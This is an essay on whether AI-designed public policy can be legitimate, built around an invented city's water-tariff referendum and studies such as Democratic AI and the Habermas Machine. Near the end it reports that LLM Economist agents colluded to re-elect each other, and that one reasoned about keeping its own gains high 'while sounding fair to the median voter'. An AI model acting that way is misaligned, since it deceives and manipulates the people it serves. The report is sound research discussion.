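The demand for reasons goes beyond a demand for correct results. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin acts wrongly even if the defendant is guilty. The reasons must also be about the person affected. Police may fine a driver for going over the measured limit, but not for owning a type of sports car that speeders tend to drive. In version 3, the model treats a dialysis patient rather like the sports car's owner. The patient's household has readings that resemble those of houses with leaks, so it pays as if it had a leak.

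Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari do not want to ban machine learning from government. They accept that officials never gave reasons for some steps. A police officer who matches a face to a driver's license doesn't explain how, so citizens lose no explanation when a roadside camera does the same job. More generally, they think a public body may use an opaque model if the institutions around it are public and give reasons. The decision to introduce the model must be made openly and with reasons, and appeals must not go to another machine. This gives the council a partial defense of version 3. A referendum is a very public way to introduce a model, and if the campaign included real reasons for using one, the council lacks only a person who can hear the patients' appeals.

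### Whether the argument applies to a law

The argument is about administration and courts, and explicitly not about law-making. It therefore applies directly to versions 3 and 4, where the model's daily pricing is administration, but not to version 2, where the unexplained table is itself the law. Residents can compare an official's decision with the lawmaker's aims, but in a referendum the voters are the lawmaker, so there are no higher aims to compare their law with. Christiano holds that equal votes already make law-making public in the required sense.

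Laws may also generalize in ways that individual decisions may not. It would be wrong to fine someone for owning a sports car, but a legislature may tax all sports cars. It may also penalize continuous water flow at night, knowing that some households without leaks will pay.

A critic who condemns version 2 must therefore also assume that lawmakers owe reasons too. That assumption has precedent in the European Union's treaties, which require legal acts, including general legislation, to state the reasons on which they are based. Voters don't have to justify their ballots, but the council could owe a statement of reasons because it chose to put the tariff before them.

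Lazar argues that people who govern owe explanations to the whole political community, because the community authorizes their power. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell that those who govern have a right to that power and are using it properly. So residents with low water bills also have grounds to object to an unexplained tariff, even if it never costs them anything.

Part of the argument is that uninformed authorization, like uninformed consent, has doubtful moral force. Voters also need to see how the authority they have given is being used to know whether to withdraw it. These points count strongly against version 3, where voters authorize prices they have not seen, and even more strongly against version 4.

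Lazar's most relevant example for version 2 is a person who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does well. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. Likewise, a city that starts a penalty at 40 liters because a search returned that number governs itself less fully than one that knows the reason for the threshold.

Comparing the search to a horoscope is a little unfair, because the search scores each tariff against some goal, whereas horoscopes have no connection with how people's lives go. The search is more like a drug that works for reasons nobody understands, and patients sensibly prefer such a drug to a weaker one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has features that government by algorithm often lacks: researchers can run controlled trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and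 doctors and patients want the same thing. When a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can learn what the defendant would have done if released.

Water prices are closer to the drug than to the risk score, because the city could try the table in a few districts for six months and publish the bills. A careful trial might well have exposed the dialysis problem. But no trial can settle how much hardship for some households is acceptable in exchange for the water saved, and nobody made that judgment in version 2.

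Lazar argues that citizens need to know which rules a model applies, what data it learned from, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have changed the outcome, and which people made which choices. Lazar does not ask for a technical account of how the model works inside. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent out thousands of notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits. Court proceedings revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied, and nobody needed to study a neural network to see the problem. By Lazar's standard, a city can explain version 3 reasonably well without solving the problem of faithfulness, provided it publishes the data, the tests and the names of those responsible.

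In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) cites both arguments and calls opacity a defect of legitimacy, but means perceived legitimacy. Abiri predicts that people who can't tell why a system acted will regard even its correct decisions as arbitrary. Experiments can test this prediction because it is about attitudes. Abiri describes research in China in which the mere form of legality, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate.

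Abiri suggests substitutes for cases where nobody can explain each decision. The authority can publish stable principles for what the system should and should not do, send a short letter of reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and let people have the outcome reviewed. These measures are useful whichever kind of legitimacy is at stake. A reviewer who heard from one dialysis patient could have lifted the penalty and warned the council about the other patients. For version 4, the city would also need the public log of changes that Abiri proposes, with notice before any important change takes effect.

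### Are human laws any clearer?

Defenders of the tariff can reply that human rule-making is opaque too. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras 2026) makes this complaint about ordinary regulation. American environmental regulators balance health against economic cost largely out of public view, while lobbyists press their case, and afterward it is often impossible to recover the reasons for the decision. Elected politicians also bargain. If one councillor had wanted the leak penalty to start at 30 liters and another at 50, they might have settled on 40, and neither could have said what was special about that number.

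This is a fair point about version 2. Nobody can show that a voting age of 18 is better than 17 or 19, and the law is full of such numbers. But somebody can usually defend having a limit and setting it roughly where it is, which the council can't do for its 40 liters. Lazar adds that human institutions can account for their decisions by showing their procedure, evidence and stated rationale, without revealing anyone's private motives. The reply fails against versions 3 and 4. Even the most cynical bargain between councillors produces a text that residents can read, and hiding the motive for a rule is much less of a problem than hiding the rule itself.

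A better defense is that a law should be judged by the reasons people offer for it in public, whatever process produced it. Nobody rejects a theorem because the mathematician thought of it in a dream. This defense succeeds completely for version 1. Suppose some unknown cause led an AI to choose the night penalty, and the AI added the note about leaking pipes later. The note would misdescribe the computation, but its merit as a reason for the law would depend only on whether continuous flow at night usually comes from a leak, and any plumber can comment on that. Lazar objects that a good justification for a decision doesn't show that the right people made it in the right way, but in version 1 an open campaign and a fair vote can show that.

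For version 2, this defense amounts to advice to look for good reasons for the table before the vote. If the council finds them, the table becomes version 1. But a chatbot will write a plausible case for almost any number, so the council could also ask for the best case for 60 liters. If that case is equally convincing, the council has found a reason to have a threshold but no reason to prefer this one.

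Version 3 has no published prices for the reasons to support, so residents would have to use the explanation to predict their bills. If the explanation is unfaithful, those predictions may be wrong. Faithfulness therefore matters much more in versions 3 and 4 than in version 1, where people can judge the rule directly.

The remaining reply is that engineers can design AI systems to be explainable from the start. Hofweber and colleagues agree that a single large model would be even more inscrutable than a human regulator, since nobody could tell whether its stated reasons had determined its decision. They propose a system of many AI agents, each representing one group's preferences. A published rule combines these preferences into a recommendation, and a human regulator accepts it or explains why not. They illustrate the choice of rule with a decision about where to put several polluting power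 plants. Under simple majority voting, one neighborhood gets all the plants because everyone else votes to put them there. If votes count in proportion to the harm people would suffer, the plants are more likely to be spread out. Under either rule, the public can see which value decided the outcome.

With such a system, the council could say whose interests had shaped the water tariff and how much each had counted. That would supply the reasons missing from version 2, and could do the same for version 3 if the result were a formula simple enough to print on the ballot. But nobody has yet built such a system for regulation, and the agents might be opaque models of what people want. The system would also have helped the dialysis patients only if someone had thought to include them as a group. In version 4, explainable design works only if a person reviews and explains every retrained model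 before it sets any prices.

*The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (Frost 2024) argues that even a perfectly transparent model would lack something. Frost sees a public administration as a community whose members keep track of what the public wants by learning from one another and from elected representatives, partly through unwritten practical knowledge. A billing clerk who hears from three dialysis patients in a week can mention it to a colleague, who can mention it to a council member. Plenty of offices don't work like this, and a city could keep its clerks alongside the model. But in versions 3 and 4 the model does the work through which clerks would come across such cases, whereas clerks who apply a fixed table themselves can notice where it goes wrong.

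## Deferring to experts, and whether an AI can be one

Residents of the invented city drink its water because chemists have declared it safe, though few residents could check the chemists' work. Democracies depend on this kind of trust, so the tariff is not illegitimate merely because voters can't understand its design. The council could say that it relied on the AI as an expert, just as councils routinely rely on human experts.

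### The technocratic case

In its strongest form, the argument for letting an AI design policy starts from what people suffer when governments decide badly:

1. Some tariffs are better than others by standards that most residents share, such as still having water in August.
2. An AI system can design better tariffs than a council or an electorate can.
3. Choosing a worse tariff when a better one is available imposes avoidable harm on people who cannot opt out.
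4. Therefore the city should use the AI's tariff, and a referendum gives residents the power to refuse it.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan supports something like the third premise by comparing electorates with juries. A defendant has a right not to be imprisoned by jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan argues that citizens have a similar right against laws that result from incompetent decisions. The second premise is also plausible, because a search can test millions of tariffs against ten years of meter readings, which no committee could do.

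This position differs from plain technocracy because residents keep a veto. The AI's results still supply output legitimacy. But the AI was used because voters are poor judges of tariffs, and their approval doesn't mean much unless they can judge this one fairly well. A defender can reply that a veto protects people from gross abuse without requiring fine judgment, since someone who cannot rank two tariffs can still refuse one that triples their bill. This is a good reply for versions 1 and 2, where residents can look up their bill in a table, but in versions 3 and 4 they don't see the bill until after the vote.

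In a more moderate version of the output argument, algorithms have no authority, and people use them to estimate what a policy would do. If a government wanted stricter asylum rules, for example, an algorithm could estimate how many people deported under those rules would face torture. Voters who had heard only slogans would then know more about what they were choosing. Citizens would need to understand the issues the algorithm handles, control which issues it handles, and be able to challenge its results. Parliaments could do much of this for them, since individuals rarely win such challenges alone.

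This is a convincing case for using AI before a vote. It supports version 1 of the tariff and would support testing the others, but it doesn't support version 3, in which a model sets the prices. Some people also hope that algorithms will free policy from voters' irrational demands. That hope is hard to reconcile with a referendum, which asks the same voters to approve the policy.

### Knowing better and being in charge

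In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know more than others about which ones are better. But he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule, objecting, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat and still have no right to impose that diet.

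Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept, and claims of superior knowledge rarely meet this standard. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. Even if educated people know more, they may share unidentified biases that outweigh their knowledge. A resident could have the same suspicion about an AI system trained on water use in homes with hardly any medical equipment.

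The council can answer Estlund's question by pointing to the referendum. For versions 1 and 2, it can say that nothing makes the AI boss, because the AI only proposed a table and the voters adopted it. In version 3, the AI keeps setting what each household pays, so the council has to say that the voters gave it that authority. Someone who voted no can then ask what entitled the majority to give it.

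Estlund thinks that democratic decisions have authority partly because discussion and voting tend to produce better results than chance. Equal votes alone would not satisfy him, because flipping a coin also treats everyone equally, and people would not accept it as a way to make laws. Voters who can read a price table and argue about it may well do better than chance. But if they have seen no prices, they have little to go on except the general idea and the council's reputation, and their decision may be little better than chance.

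John Danaher, a legal philosopher, applied Estlund's worry to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. If algorithms produce better results, the reasoning that favors rule by experts also favors rule by algorithms. People would then live under procedures they can neither take part in nor understand, and Danaher thinks this threatens the procedures' legitimacy even if the results are good.

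Danaher considers two responses, resistance and accommodation. Resistance means keeping algorithms out of public decisions and giving up their benefits. Accommodation means using algorithms while keeping people involved, for example by having humans review the results or by improving people's abilities. Danaher doubts that either will succeed without sacrificing other things people value. A referendum on the tariff is a form of accommodation, but it involves people only once. In version 4, residents could vote and then have no part in the pricing decisions that followed.

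A government could drop even that one vote, use AI to infer what its citizens want, and act on the results. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) rejects this because political legitimacy is rooted in informed consent, which such a system could not secure. The paper concedes that good outcomes matter to some extent, and that the idea appeals partly because a machine might outsmart flawed humans.

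### Citizens choose ends and experts choose means

Critics of technocracy still have to explain how people can govern a subject they don't understand. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that citizens need only decide who should hold a power and within what limits, as the law does with insurers, and can leave the technical questions to others.

Christiano, whose account of equal votes supported the majority's authority, gives the fullest version of this idea in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). Citizens choose the aims of policy, and experts work out the means. Ivanković explains why in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (2015). Most people have the talent to understand economics or law, but they have full-time jobs of their own. They understand their own values and interests, though, so they can remain "in the driver's seat" by choosing society's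 basic aims and the trade-offs between them. They usually do this by choosing between packages of aims that parties and associations offer.

Cristina Lafont similarly argues in *A militant defence of democracy* (2020) that a central bank may set interest rates if citizens have first settled the priorities that guide it, such as preventing unemployment and inflation. She adds that in a pandemic, doctors and economists can describe the hard choices, but citizens must decide how much personal risk to ask of first responders.

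The tariff referendum nearly reversed this division. The council asked residents to approve a finished set of means, which is the part of policy that Christiano thinks they are worst placed to judge. Nobody asked them how much hardship they would accept in return for how much water. In version 1, residents can at least see the designers' aims from the printed reasons, but in version 2 they would have to infer them from a column of prices.

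Leaving the means to experts is safe only if other people can keep the experts in check. In Ivanković's account, Christiano relies on several conditions. Civil society must be diverse enough to support experts with different perspectives, so that no single group dominates. Some people must be able to explain expert knowledge to those who lack it. Citizens must also be able to see, at least roughly, whether policy is achieving the aims they chose.

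Whether an AI counts as an expert depends partly on the kind of AI. Christiano borrows the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, knows the ideas and arguments of those who study it, and can test these and apply them to new problems. The search in version 2 doesn't qualify, because it compares scores and has no beliefs about water. It is an instrument, and the expert is whoever built it. A language model is a better candidate, since the best ones can discuss pricing theory, criticize a tariff and adapt it to another city.

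Competence of this kind does not put the AI under anyone's control. Bertsou and colleagues compare human and AI technocracy in a 2026 handbook chapter. According to the summary in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question, and can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. Christiano's conditions protect people's ability to do these things, and an AI-designed policy can meet some of those conditions.

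**Rival experts.** The city could commission a second AI system and publish both tariffs. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt recommends a similar practice, "agonistic machine learning," which requires anyone who bases decisions on a model to explore other ways of modeling the same people or events. But if both systems learned from the same meter records, in which someone had labeled dialysis as leakage, they would make the same mistake, and their agreement would be little evidence that the tariffs were sound.

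Rivals also have to argue with one another in public. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) holds that AI cannot take part in the public exchange from which law derives its legitimacy. This is plainly true of the search in version 2, but less obvious for a chatbot, which can keep answering objections. However, an engineer who defends the tariff at a public meeting can be persuaded that it is wrong and go back and change it, while a chatbot's concession has no effect unless a person acts on it.

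**Informed intermediaries.** Christiano describes a chain in which an economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, the analyst explains it to a politician or a journalist, and they explain it to the public. Each person understands enough of what the previous one knows to pass on the main reasons. For version 1, the chain could run from a water engineer to a council member to a nurse. Version 2's chain fails at the first step because the engineer has no reasons to pass on. For version 3, data scientists could explain what the model learned from and how it performed in tests. Version 4 needs a new explanation every year, and journalists may have stopped covering it by the fifth.

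Ivanković argues, against Christiano, that those who present a choice also influence it, because people often respond differently to equivalent descriptions. The same charge could get different votes if it were called a "leak penalty" rather than a "surcharge on continuous night flow".

A track record of good results elsewhere can justify trust in an unexplained system, as it does for a drug whose mechanism is unknown, but only if it covers the cases that matter. Suppose the city has 200,000 households, 120 of which have a dialysis machine. A model that wrongly classified all 120 as having leaks and made no other mistake would still be right about 99.94 percent of households. The city therefore needs separate results for people with unusual needs, and in version 4 it needs them for every new model.

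### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes replacing experts with betting markets. Under his system, which he calls futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and the markets decide which policies would raise it.

For the tariff, the city would adopt a score from 0 to 100 that combined, say, reservoir levels and household bills two years from now. Traders would then bet on the score in two markets. Bets in the first count only if the tariff passes, bets in the second count only if it fails, and bets that don't count are refunded. If the price is 64 in the first market and 59 in the second, traders expect the tariff to raise the score by five points, and the tariff becomes law.

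An opaque AI could easily trade in this system like anyone else. Nobody would need to know its reasons, because its owner would lose money on bad predictions. Rival experts would also have an incentive to come forward. A nurse who knew about the dialysis problem, for example, could profit by betting against the tariff.

The nurse would profit only if the score counted what happened to dialysis patients. A loss to 120 households would barely move an average of 200,000 bills, so the market could predict the penalty's effects perfectly and still approve it. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of score. Choosing one is harder than voting to "save water and protect the sick", because whoever chooses must decide how much hardship a given amount of saved water is worth. A price of 64 also gives a patient no reason for the penalty. Futarchy does have one clear advantage over the city's referendum,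 in that it asks the public or its representatives which ends to pursue.

### When deference is blind

Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) sets a stricter test for leaving decisions to others. The book argues against blind deference, and Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) distinguishes three meanings of the phrase. Deference is politically blind when people have no reason to expect another's decisions to match those they would make themselves if they thought the matter through with the relevant information. It is reflectively blind when they have no reason at all to defer to that party, and informationally blind when they know nothing about the issue.

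Lafont objects on democratic grounds to political blindness. Suppose a resident knows nothing about water pricing but votes yes because a patients' group with similar priorities has checked the tariff. This resident is blind only in the informational sense, which Lafont accepts, and people use many political cues this way. Another resident votes yes because the AI system has an outstanding engineering record. The record is a reason to defer, so this resident isn't reflectively blind. But the deference is still politically blind, because the record doesn't show whether the system's priorities match the resident's own.

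Lafont argues that freely choosing to defer does not make the arrangement democratic. If it did, citizens who authorized a dictator to make all political decisions would be living in a democracy so long as they could later change their minds. Lafont (2020), in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, also holds that citizens are alienated from even excellent decisions if they can't tell whether they could reasonably endorse the reasons behind them. If this is right, the vote alone cannot legitimize version 3, because it shows only that residents chose to defer to the model.

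The argument also applies to the referendum itself. Lafont thinks that expecting people to accept a decision simply because a majority made it demands blind deference too. Votes can still be binding, in Lafont's view, because citizens can accept a decision they think mistaken as reasonable and therefore legitimate, provided they can keep contesting it in public and in court and demand proper reasons. The dialysis patients would need somebody to answer their challenge with reasons, which nobody could do in version 2.

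Blind support can also make a policy look more popular than it is. Suppose 20,000 of the 97,200 yes voters approved the tariff only because an AI had designed it. The other voters would then have opposed it by 82,800 to 77,200. Lafont worries about the same effect when people vote for whatever a citizens' panel recommends.

### Replies to Lafont

The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks that people can govern themselves by deferring, if they use their own judgment in deciding to defer. Lafont discusses two of Goodin's examples. In one, a citizen accepts majority decisions because of a 1969 proof by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. The tariff vote pleased 54 percent of voters, and the opposite result would have pleased only 46 percent. Lafont agrees that this deference isn't blind, because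 the citizen has a reason to expect decisions that match their own views. The dialysis patients can't reason this way about medical water use, because they will lose every vote on it unless others vote with them in mind.

Goodin's other citizen defers to majorities because they are most likely to be correct, and regards correctness as the main virtue of a decision. Goodin calls this self-government too, and the same could be said of a resident who defers to a very accurate AI. Lafont answers that people cannot make a decision their own merely by learning that it is probably correct. Someone who defers to a majority that accepts gene editing of embryos doesn't know whether it is permissible because it is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks. These reasons have different implications for other issues, so the person can't fit the decision with their other beliefs.

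This disagreement is smaller than it looks when the only question is how to achieve a given aim. If residents have already said what they want from a tariff, the correct tariff is the one that best achieves it, so they have reason to expect an accurate AI's design to match their aims. Lafont's point is much stronger when the tariff has to weigh some people's hardship against other people's water, because which tariff is correct then depends on whose values the designer used.

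In *A Citizen-Centered Theory*, Jane Mansbridge (2020) objects that Lafont's concept is too absolute. She argues that deference lies on a spectrum and that democratic legitimacy is always partial. People have learned that they sometimes achieve their goals better by putting an institution, such as a court or a central bank, beyond their immediate control. If citizens authorized the institution and can monitor it and revoke its power, they are not deferring blindly. Mansbridge would ask how much deference an institution requires, how good the justification is, how democratically people adopted it, and what means of control remain.

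These questions apply well to the tariff. A water-pricing model has far less power than Lafont's dictator, and the city adopted it by referendum and can repeal it. Monitoring is the weak point, because citizens can watch a central bank that publishes and explains its decisions, but in version 3 each household sees only its own bill. A patient could take months to learn that others had the same problem, and the right to revoke the model is of little use until people know they have reason to use it.

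André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg propose a middle way, which they call "semi-blind" deference, to minipublics. These are panels of randomly selected citizens who study an issue and make a recommendation. On Lafont's account, the proposal is that citizens may follow the panel without further study when it confirms what they already think. They should look at other sources and arguments when they are undecided, when the panel contradicts them, or when it was nearly evenly split. Lafont approves of this advice but doesn't consider it blind at all, since people are using their own opinions or checking the panel's.

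Voters could treat an AI's proposal the same way, with repeated runs in place of the panel's vote. If ten runs of the search with slightly different settings all start the penalty between 38 and 42 liters, the threshold is at least stable. If the starting points range from 20 to 90 liters, voters should regard the threshold on the ballot as close to arbitrary. Agreement between runs would not show that the search counted the right things.

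In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* (2020), Christiano finds a more general difficulty, central to Lafont's account of self-government and blind deference, and argues that Lafont's case against replacing elections with random selection is good but insufficient. Citizens often know little about politics and decide on slim grounds, and Christiano thinks defenders of democracy must deal with the problems that made random selection attractive. In *Defending Democratic Participation Against Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont replies that these worries have antidemocratic roots and that people should criticize them instead of answering them in their own terms. Lafont holds that avoiding blind deference is a minimal condition of self-government. Christiano seems right that the problem won't go away if defenders of democracy decline to answer it. A city with 180,000 voters and one complicated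 tariff has to give the voters some way to judge the tariff.

### What a tariff voter would need to know

Imagine a retired teacher who has no interest in machine learning but wants the reservoirs to last and doesn't want anyone to pay more for being ill. The teacher would need to know several things to have a reason to expect that the tariff serves these aims.

Whether the teacher should defer to the AI system depends partly on what it was trying to achieve. If its score counted only the water saved, the teacher has some reason to expect full reservoirs but none to expect protection for the sick. It also depends on how the system weighed these aims against each other. Suppose the score adds one point for every 10,000 liters saved per day and subtracts one for every household that suffers a large increase. A night penalty that saves 1.5 million liters and hurts 120 dialysis households scores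 150 − 120 = 30, so the system includes it. If the teacher thinks each of those households should count double, the score is 150 − 240 = −90, and the teacher would leave the penalty out. An official could truthfully say that the system "took hardship into account" under either weighting.

The teacher would also need someone with no stake in the tariff's success to provide results for the people this concern is about. In versions 1 and 2, a patients' association could calculate typical bills from the printed table, but in version 3 it would need access to the model. If the teacher knows what the association stands for, its verdict is enough, and the teacher doesn't have to read any of this.

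Version 2 therefore does better on Lafont's definition of political blindness than one might expect of a policy that comes without reasons. The tariff's effects alone can give voters grounds to expect that it will match their aims, even if they never learn why the search chose 40 liters. They would still lack the reasons that Lafont thinks people need to endorse a decision as their own.

In version 4, the association's verdict covers only the first model. The teacher would also need the ban on medical charges that a separate vote on limits could impose, and would need the association to test each new model before it takes effect. With both in place, the teacher would rely mainly on the ban and the testers, and much less on the AI.

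## Experiments in which an AI designed the policy and people voted

The retired teacher could also find out what the tariff does by living under it for a few months. In one series of experiments, people judged an AI's policy this way, without any explanation, and then voted on it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had an AI system invent a rule for sharing money among the players of a game. They call the method Democratic AI because they trained the system to win votes. Most of the team worked at the AI company DeepMind.

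### The game

Four strangers play a game online. In each round, every player gets some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a "referee," which is usually a rule, divides it among the players. One player gets ten coins a round, and the other three get two, four, six or eight coins each, or ten in the version with equal incomes. The ten-coin player is chosen at random, and incomes stay the same throughout.

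How the referee divides the fund affects how much people contribute. If everyone gets an equal share, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4 of the 1.6 coins it becomes. Each player therefore ends up with more by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

Koster and colleagues took three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their income they gave, so 2 coins out of 4 earn as much as 5 out of 10. In the first experiment, 756 people played under these rules. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to give more but the rich player did not, which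 left less to share.

Suppose Ana has 10 coins and Ben, Cleo and Dan have 4 each. Together they put 10 coins into the fund, and these become 16. The table shows each player's total at the end of the round, which is the coins they kept plus their share of the fund.

| Player | Gave | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | AI's rule (sketch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 10 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
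| Ben | 3 of 4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| Cleo | 2 of 4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Dan | 1 of 4 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 3.0 |

The AI's rule is a neural network with no simple formula, so the last column approximates it. The approximation divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of income each player gave, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but pays nothing to players who gave less than half their income. The AI's actual rule pays those players almost nothing.

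Under the equal split, Dan gives the least but finishes ahead of Ben and Cleo. The libertarian rule corrects this but leaves Ana further ahead of everyone. The AI's rule is hard on Ana and Dan, and it gives Ana a strong incentive to contribute more. If Ana gave five coins, half of her income, instead of four, she would finish with about 10 coins instead of 6. Under the equal split, giving the fifth coin would leave her 0.6 coins worse off.

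### Training a rule to win votes

Training the AI on live players would have taken far too long, so the researchers built artificial ones. They used about 4,000 sets of data from earlier games to train neural networks to predict what a person would contribute next. The simulated players also voted. In earlier tests, people's votes had depended mostly on how much a rule paid them relative to their income, so the chance of a vote for rule A over rule B was

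1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4 × (a − b)))

where a and b are the player's total payouts under each rule, divided by the player's income per round. Take someone with 4 coins a round who receives 60 coins in all under A and 56 under B. Then a is 15 and b is 14, and the simulated player votes for A about 80 percent of the time.

A second network then learned by trial and error how to divide the fund, with simulated votes as its reward. It competed for these votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among many mixtures of the human-designed rules. After 10,000 updates, the researchers stopped training the network and tested it on new people.

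Those people first played ten practice rounds with an equal split. They then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in an order that varied between groups. They knew the referees only as A and B, and nobody told them which one an AI had designed or how either worked. Finally, they voted for the referee they wanted for four more rounds.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
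|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| AI rule trained on "rational" players | 421 of 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | (244 players) | 62% |

The first three rivals appeared in the second experiment, and the others in the third and fourth. The first three experiments had 4,776 participants in total. The article gives 2,508 for the second, which apparently excludes the group that voted on the equal split.

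In the third experiment, the rival rule came from an AI trained with simulated players who cared only about maximizing their own returns. When incomes were unequal, the rule paid the rich player little and gave most of the money to the other three, who had three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and the group became poorer. Favoring the majority failed here because the majority needed the rich player's money, but a minority with nothing the others need would not have that protection.

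For the fourth experiment, 61 former players trained for up to an hour as referees and earned £2 for every vote they won. They were more reluctant than the AI to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for giving a large part of their income.

The AI's rule did not win in every condition. When the rich player had ten coins and the others had two each, it lost to the liberal egalitarian rule by 210 votes to 162, according to the breakdown in Koster and colleagues' preprint of the study. Players also answered questions after the vote, and by far the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they expected to do better under personally. The votes are therefore good evidence that most players found the AI's rule profitable, but weaker evidence that they found it fair.

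### What the AI had found, and who understood it

The researchers designed the network without memory to make its rule easier to understand. Each payout depends only on incomes and contributions in the current round, so a player who gave nothing earlier is not penalized for it later. After training, they calculated payouts for every combination of contributions and drew the results as a colored map, which they used to describe the rule in words. The rule pays people according to the share of their income they contribute, and pays almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half.

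This description is a considerable success for anyone who wants AI-designed policies to be intelligible, and the AI still won the election, even against human referees who could remember earlier rounds. But it describes only what the rule does. Koster and colleagues explain the penalty by saying that people in such dilemmas want to be able to punish free riders. That justifies having a threshold, but not putting it near one half.

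The players had even less information, because they voted without seeing the map or the description. When asked which referee was more transparent or predictable, they tended to choose the AI's rule over the equal split, even though an equal split is about as simple as a rule can be. Perhaps they meant that they could predict their own payouts, which under an equal split depend heavily on what other people give. Either way, voters' sense that they understand a policy doesn't reliably show how simple the policy is.

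In one respect, the players were better informed than the city's residents would be under version 3. After each round, the players saw what all four of them had given and received, while residents would see only their own water bills.

### Later work

Koster and colleagues still had to choose a rival for the AI to beat in training. *HCMD-zero* (2022) describes a way to avoid this choice, and *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, explains how it works. Players play two games under a random rule for dividing the fund and vote for the game they preferred. The researchers train simulated players on these votes, use them to produce a slightly more popular rule, and try that rule on new people. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by humans.

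The review also describes an earlier project without human voters, the AI Economist, in which an AI set taxes for simulated workers to make them both productive and equal. It chose rates above 50 percent at every income level, with the highest rates, up to 80 percent, on people with lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues remark that this is unlikely to be politically palatable.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used up to 100 language-model agents as workers, with incomes and occupations based on US census data. One AI proposed tax schedules, and the agents decided how much to work. In one set-up, the AI's schedule raised the simulation's measure of welfare by 93 percent over the actual US tax rates, although a schedule found by systematic search did better. In another, the agents elected the tax planner every year. With three agents, two kept electing each other and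 left the third about 25 percent worse off. In its recorded reasoning, one candidate considered how to keep its own gains high "while sounding fair to the median voter."

These elections can't give a tax any input legitimacy, because no people took part. As rehearsals, they may still show a city how a proposal could go wrong. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) also has no human voters. Its planner tries to infer the hidden traits of simulated agents and maximizes the sum of their returns. A tariff designed this way could harm the dialysis households whenever everyone else's total gain exceeded those households' losses.

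*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, published in 2025, reports another experiment with human players, this time sharing a resource that, like water, can be used up. The AI's rule shared the resource more equally when it was abundant. It produced higher returns, greater equality and fewer excluded players. These results would support a claim to output legitimacy.

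Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, describe the research as largely a proof of concept. They say that training an AI on votes gives only a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. They also warn that people may try to manipulate a system if they know it is learning from them. For example, residents who knew that the city's AI would use this year's meter readings to design next year's tariff might leave a tap running to get a more generous allowance.

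### When the AI writes the words

Players in the sharing game could vote but not object to part of a rule or suggest a change. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that takes objections. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought free and rational discussion would lead to agreement.

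A group of about five people write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting formula picks the likely favorites. The members then rank these favorites themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The language model uses the criticisms to draft new versions, and the members vote again. The members know that an algorithm writes the statements.

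The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups compared the AI's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for winning. People preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but they still won more agreement after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found them clearer and better at expressing the majority's view, but found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view, a result also reported in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

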